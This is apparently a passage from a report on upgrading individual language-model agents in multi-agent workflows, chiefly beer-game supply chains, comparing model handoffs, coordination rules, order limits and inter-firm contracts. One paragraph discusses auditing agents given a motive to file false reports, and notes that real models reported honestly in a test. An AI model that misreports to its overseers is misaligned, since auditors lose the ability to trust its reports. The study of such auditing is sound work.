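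The most direct evidence on combining weaker and stronger models comes from *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), which tested switching models partway through software repairs. The weaker models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the stronger ones were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Who worked on the repair | Claude, solved | GPT, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model only | 60.7% | 58.7% |
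| Weaker, then stronger with the full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Weaker, then stronger with the edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model only | 79.2% | 83.7% |

The stronger model improved the result every time, but it closed less than half the gap when given the full record. It did better without the weaker model's notes and failed attempts. This resembles the wholesaler's difficulty with distorted orders, except that a coding agent can ignore the notes and inspect the files itself.

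Switching to Opus with the full record still cost $1.61 per repair, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start. When the stronger model went first and the weaker one finished, the full record helped the weaker model.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a web-research task, a weaker Claude model coordinating stronger ones scored 42%, while a team of only stronger models scored 32%. The task had 100 questions, so that gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. In a separate set of mixed teams on the same task, those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 points lower than all-strong teams. Comparisons with all-strong teams also don't show how upgrading one agent would affect a weak team.

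The same study is a source for the claim that teams of agents multiply errors, by 17.2 times when the agents work separately and 4.4 times when a coordinator checks their work. Those figures are estimates from records of the agents' work, but the error rates in the teams' final results were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The measure that produced the larger figures also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors.

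Adding agents is different from making one more capable, but it can also reduce performance, even when all the agents are equally capable. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model take turns discussing questions. Small models did not reliably improve with more agents. A larger Qwen model answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The test used only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the peak at four agents depends on a handful of answers.

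### When better rules help more than stronger members

If a group fails because information doesn't reach the right agent, making an agent more capable may not help. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared stronger models with better rules for sharing and checking information. In one task, the group had to use 16 clue cards to pick the right answer from 12 options, and no agent saw enough cards to solve it alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model under rules for collecting and checking every clue beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without those rules by 58 percentage points.

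The small model was more accurate when the rules gathered more of the decisive clues. It was right 26% of the time when they gathered only 36% of the clues, and always right when they gathered all of them. In another task, several reports repeated the same mistake, and a rule that checked each report against its source gave the small model a lead of 68 points.

Stronger members help more than rules when they can do what the rules do themselves. In three other tasks, Han gave newer models the raw material and tested whether the rules still helped. They didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, and still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot. Each task had only ten trials, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general point.

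The ordering chain has both kinds of problem. A rule that passes on customer demand provides information that capability can't. Counting the goods already on order is only arithmetic, and most of the models that Joo and colleagues tested did much of it without a rule.

Rules also fail when nobody can check whether agents follow them. In Han's simulation, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%, but penalties had no effect if audits couldn't detect a false report. The simulated agents had a motive to lie, but when Han put real language models in a similar position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. The simulation is therefore little help in estimating how often such models would need auditing.

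### Workflows that resemble an ordering chain

Restocking is the closest match, whether the goods are groceries, spare parts or hospital supplies. It has all five features if a different agent orders for each site or firm.

Computing capacity can work in a similar way. One agent requests servers for an application, a second requests machines for the cluster that hosts it, and a third buys hardware for the data centre. Each may see only the requests from the layer above. Suppose an application has four servers and needs eight, and new ones take two periods to start. An agent that ignores servers already starting up asks for four, then for four more, and ends up with 12. The cluster agent sees two large requests and may add a reserve of its own. Mistakes at this layer should be shorter and cheaper than in the beer supply chain because servers are easier to give back than beer, but purchased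 hardware is much harder to return.

The result can carry over to task queues when agents resend late work. If a planning agent sends out ten tasks, gets four results by its deadline and resends the other six, the worker's queue has received 16 tasks for ten pieces of work. The longer queue delays the next results and prompts more resending. A program can stop this by numbering each task and discarding duplicates. Duplicate orders for beer are harder to detect because the cases are identical.

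Delay alone doesn't make a workflow resemble the supply chain. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that teams of coding agents suffer from conflicting edits and from slow agents that hold up the rest. One late agent may waste the others' time, but the delay doesn't grow from stage to stage unless the others respond by asking for more work than they need.

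Teams that draft a document, review code or vote on an answer are less like the ordering chain. Their members usually share a result, and none of them has to work off a surplus later. A stronger member is therefore more likely to help, as it did in the software repairs. Agents that share a rate-limited service run a different risk, because they may all send requests at the same time.

None of these studies upgraded a single agent in a capacity-scaling system or a task queue. The argument that an upgrade would do harm there is based on how those systems work, so a firm would have to measure the effect in its own system.

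## How to upgrade agents in a coordinated workflow

A firm can check an upgrade in five steps. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others, and the supporting experiments are simulations.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Measure the whole workflow | experiments showing that one agent's cost and the total can move apart |
| Test every placement | inference from one result that nobody has repeated |
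| Choose whom to upgrade | experiments for upgrading everyone, weaker evidence for starting at the retailer |
| Limit extreme orders | experiments with a limit on all four agents |
| Agree terms between firms | mostly theory, with some experiments on shared demand |

### Measure the whole workflow

The score sheet for an ordering chain should include total cost, the upgraded agent's own cost, the cost of the worst run, the variation between runs, and the order variance and backlog at each stage. The hypothetical wholesaler upgrade from earlier, with two more measures added, shows the warning sign.

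| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's own cost | 200 | 160 |
| Retailer's backlog, in cases × periods | 60 | 110 |
| Mean total cost | 700 | 730 |
| Total cost in the worst run | 1,100 | 1,500 |

At a backlog cost of 1.0, the retailer's longer waits account for 50 of the 70 that the other three stages lose.

Worst runs are comparable only between teams that played the same number of games, because more games give more chances of a bad one.

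The sheet also needs a separate line for failed calls. In Amar's first round of tests, eight of GPT-6 Luna's 288 calls failed because the account allowed only 20 requests a minute and three models were running in parallel. The program entered these failures as orders of zero and counted them as broken rules, so a rate limit looked like erratic ordering and a failure to follow instructions. Amar now records failed calls, their causes and waiting times separately from the agents' decisions, and keeps the results of superseded runs.

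### Test every placement before release

Jiang and colleagues' design is a reasonable template. Six teams each play with and without shared data, which makes 12 conditions. With 32 games per condition, 20 periods per game and four decisions per period, the test covers 30,720 decisions. The agents' goal should stay the same throughout, so that each team's two conditions differ only in whether data are shared.

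Every cell should face the same demand paths, because comparing cells path by path can show when an average misleads. The typhoon warning that Joo and colleagues tested raised the average cost of the GPT-6.1 Terra chain, but the cost rose on only five of the ten paths, as expected by chance. Ten paths are enough only when the cost changes in the same direction on nearly all of them, as it did for the Opus chain, where it rose on every path. Even then, their paired test can't give a p-value below about 0.002.

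By the earlier power estimate, 32 games can easily miss a 10% change in cost, so this first round is best treated as a screening test. The placement with the lowest cost was probably also a little lucky, so a second round should compare it with the original team on new demand paths. If costs vary by 26% between runs, 107 games per team are enough to detect a 10% difference, and they add 17,120 decisions.

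The test should include a simple scripted rule as a baseline. Joo and colleagues used an order-up-to rule with fixed targets, which they chose using 400 demand paths kept out of the main test. A textbook formula gave a safety stock of 2 units at every stage, but they found that 4 units were cheaper everywhere except at the factory, because suppliers sometimes run short and deliver late. The rule beat all four language models in calm conditions, and a firm that gets the same result may not need to upgrade its agents.

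The test should include at least one disruption, because calm conditions can make a lean chain look better than it is. A port closure without early warning added 55 to the cost of the scripted chain, 47 to Terra's and about 15 to that of the chain run by Opus, which held much more stock. The scripted chain was still the cheapest overall, but its lead over Terra shrank from 25 to 17.

Agents may also run down their stock if they know when the game ends. Joo and colleagues simulated 40 days but told the agents that the business would run for about 60.

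In their article for managers, Long and colleagues recommend starting with pilots that clearly limit what the agents can do. If the firm has a digital twin, a simulation of its own supply chain, they suggest placing the agents in it. They write that autonomous supply chains have arrived "at least in the lab". A firm could use a pilot to find out whether its own chain behaves like the simulated ones.

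### Choose whom to upgrade

The evidence best supports upgrading every agent. Doing so lowered total cost in both model families that Jiang and colleagues tested and in both comparisons by Long and colleagues.

If the budget covers only one agent, the retailer is the natural first choice in an ordering chain. Upgrading the retailer was the only single upgrade that helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. One reason, from the earlier stage calculation, is that every stage above the retailer amplifies its random variation. Nobody has tested whether the more general rule, to start with the agent nearest the original signal, holds in other workflows, or which agent to upgrade second. The best choice may change after the first upgrade, as it did in the example of the sophisticated wholesaler and distributor, so each further upgrade needs its own test.

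Another option is to estimate which agent matters most before paying for a stronger model. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-MAP*, do this by changing the agents' instructions slightly and watching what happens to the final result. For each agent, the method goes as follows:

1. Write up to ten variations of the agent's prompt that keep its role and output format. One might add a check, for example, and another might clarify what the next agent needs.
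2. Run the whole workflow with each variation, leaving the other agents alone, and record the change in the error rate.
3. Use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how far each variation is from the original prompt and in which direction.
4. Divide each change in the error rate by that distance, and fit a linear model to the results.

The model in the last step is

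change in error rate / distance ≈ g · u

where u is the direction of the prompt change and g is the set of slopes that the method estimates. The length of g is the agent's priority score. Suppose a prompt change of size 0.2 lowers the error rate by 4 points at one agent and by half a point at another. The slopes in that direction are 20 and 2.5 points per unit of distance, so the first agent looks like the better target. Ten variations can't pin down slopes in all 512 dimensions of the embedding, so the method uses only the directions that the variations cover and shrinks large estimates towards zero.

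Mao and colleagues tested the scores on six workflows for programming, question answering and mathematics, which had 20 agents between them. All the agents started on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The researchers then upgraded each agent in turn to each of five stronger models. The results show how well any method of choosing upgrades would have done.

| Agent to upgrade | Average gain in the workflow's score, points |
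|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.4 |
| Agent that writes the answer or code | 11.5 to 12.3 |
| IF-MAP's choice | 12.4 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 13.5 |

IF-MAP nearly doubled the gain from a random choice. But the common-sense rule of upgrading an agent that writes the answer or the code seems to do about as well. In five of the six workflows, the best agent to upgrade was one of these. The second row shows the rule's gain, calculated here from the gains that Mao and colleagues publish for each agent. It is a range because three agents in the mathematics workflow could fit the rule. The rule was chosen with hindsight, so both it and IF-MAP's small lead over it need to be tested on new workflows.

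All ten probes per agent also seem necessary. With only three, the gain was 6.7 points, hardly more than from choosing at random.

Only eight of the 100 single upgrades in the same data lowered the workflow's score. All eight involved the agent that combines candidate answers, and the largest loss was 1.4 points, or fewer than two problems in that test. Harm from a single upgrade therefore seems rare and small in pipelines whose agents share one result.

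The method is harder to apply to an ordering chain. The priority score measures how strongly the result responds to changes in an agent, so upgrading an agent with a high score could make the result much worse. Total cost would have to replace the error rate, and each variation would need many games because costs vary so much between runs. Testing ten variations for each of four agents, at 32 games per variation, would take 102,400 decisions. Testing the original team and the four single upgrades directly would take 12,800.

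The method saves money by running the probes on the cheap model, though it never reduces the number of configurations to run. One set of scores can also guide upgrades to several different models. In Mao and colleagues' tests, upgrading only the chosen agent used about 64% fewer of the stronger model's tokens than upgrading every agent, but finding and testing that agent took about ten times as many tokens from the small model. That makes sense for a workflow that will run many times. Mao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of workflows with every agent upgraded, so readers can't compare the tokens saved with the performance given up.

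Other work suggests that some teams need only one strong member. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which presents a method for training teams of agents, tested a search team with a 7-billion-parameter model as its top-level verifier and 3-billion-parameter models in the two other roles. This team performed almost as well as one with the larger model in all three roles and cost 41.8% less to run. The comparison covers only those two teams, so it doesn't show that the verifier was the best place for the strong model. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) goes further and chooses every agent's model and prompt together, taking into account the agent's position, influence on later agents and running cost.

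### Limit extreme orders

A guardrail is a fixed limit that the program enforces whatever the agent decides. Long and colleagues gave every agent a budget for the whole game and capped its spending on orders at the money it had left. The table shows average total cost over 20 weeks.

| Model at all four stages | No limit | Budget limit | Change | Limit and shared customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
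| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 | −3% | 652 |

The 3% saving for Qwen is too small to distinguish from chance. But the limit clearly helped in the 25-week games, where Long and colleagues used Qwen-3 4B. It cut the mean cost by 22%, the cost of the worst run by 45%, and the variation between runs from 26% of the mean to 12%. The worst run with the limit cost about 1,570, slightly less than the average run without it. Adding the limit to the version of Qwen that had learned from all four stages brought only a small further improvement, presumably because that model rarely placed extreme orders.

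In the 25-week tests, each agent had a budget of twice total customer demand. Customers bought 184 cases, so an agent could order at most 368 if each case costs one unit of budget. Long and colleagues could set this limit because they knew demand in advance, but a firm would not. A budget for the whole game also lets an agent place one enormous order, and it may then have too little left to buy what its customers need.

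A limit on each order avoids that problem, but it has to be at the right level. For example, the decisive, forgetful agent from the section on goods already on order aims for a stock of 12 and faces a rise in demand from 4 to 8.

| Largest order allowed | Orders once the pattern settles | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 every period | runs out, then backlog grows by 1 each period |
| 8 | 8 every period | stays at 4 |
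| 10 | 6 to 10 | 10 to 14 |
| 12 | 4 to 12 | 8 to 16 |
| 16 or more | 0 to 16 | 4 to 20 |

A limit of 10 removes three-quarters of the swing without making the agent more capable. A limit of 7 guarantees a growing backlog after demand rises, though it would have seemed generous when customers bought 4 cases. A limit of 8 lets the agent meet demand but never rebuild its stock, and a limit of 16 has no effect.

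The order limit in Amar's game was too loose to keep orders steady. Companies could order a full truckload of 60 units, five times the roughly 12 that customers bought per period, and orders still swung widely. Yet even this limit blocked some orders from a scripted rule that was restocking after the fire. The program should usually cut an oversized order to the limit rather than reject it, because rejection leaves the company with an order of zero, which is also extreme.

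Long and colleagues also suggest stopping new orders once stock passes a threshold. That stock figure should include goods on order as well as goods on the shelf. A forgetful agent places its excess orders while its shelves are still empty, so a rule based only on shelf stock would take effect after those orders had been placed.

None of these limits stops an agent from saving money by keeping too little stock, because such an agent never places a large order. Preventing this requires a minimum standard of service. In Amar's game, a company was disqualified if it filled less than 90% of the units its customer ordered. Every model filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, although there was no version without the rule for comparison.

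Long and colleagues put the limit on all four agents and used the same model for each. Nobody has tested whether a limit would prevent the harm caused by upgrading one agent. A limit could help if the harm comes from oversized orders, but a service standard is more likely to help if the harm comes from shortages.

### When the agents belong to different firms

Separate firms may never see the total cost, but each can check its own records for both kinds of harm. A firm's backlog shows how long its customers are waiting. The variance of the orders it places, divided by the variance of the orders it receives, shows how much variation it adds before passing orders to its supplier. If a new model lowers the firm's cost while either number rises, the saving may be raising costs for its customers or supplier. The supplier in the earlier stocking example would have seen its average shortage grow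 sixfold as its own cost fell.

A contract can make a firm pay for the losses it causes its neighbour. In that example, a fine of 1.0 per missing unit led the supplier to choose the stock that was best for the pair, which was 7. Any fine between 0.75 and 3.00 would do the same. The supplier already loses 1.00 per missing unit without a fine, and stocking 7 is its best choice when its total loss per missing unit is between 1.75 and 4.00. A fine of 0.50 would lead it to stock 6, which costs the pair 3% more than the minimum, and a fine of 4.00 would lead it to stock 8, which costs 12.5% more. Because a range of fines works, the firms don't have to reveal their exact costs to each other, although a real contract would have to cope with more products and less certain demand.

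The agent's prompt also has to include the fine. If it still lists a backlog cost of 1.0, the agent has no reason to order differently, whatever contract the firms have signed.

A customer's erratic orders can impose costs on its supplier, just as late deliveries can impose costs on the customer. The customer could commit to its planned orders a few weeks ahead and agree to change them only within a set percentage. In the example of the regular cycle, advance notice alone removed the distributor's extra cost. No language-model experiment has tested such a commitment.

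Sharing customer demand data would also make order limits easier to set. A limit of 1.25 times current demand would be 5 cases when customers buy 4 and 10 when they buy 8, so the firms wouldn't have to guess how far sales might rise. They would use average demand over several weeks so that one slow week didn't block sensible orders. Long and colleagues didn't tie their limit to demand, but each of the three models they tested with both a limit and shared demand data had its lowest costs when the two were combined.

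A supplier can also impose limits on its customers, but allocating scarce goods in proportion to current orders would set off the rationing game, in which customers order more than they need to get a larger share. Allocating goods by past sales removes most of that motive.

Firms should be wary of each training an agent only on that firm's costs. In Long and colleagues' experiment, the separately trained models did worse than the untrained model, and even with the budget limit they were not an adequate substitute for shared training. The untrained model with a limit was the better choice, and each firm can set that up without its partners' help.

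Before a firm changes its model, it could ask its neighbours to report their backlog and costs during a trial period, and agree with them on how large an increase would make it switch back to the old model. Neighbours may refuse to share full cost records but agree to report a percentage change, which is enough to detect an increase.
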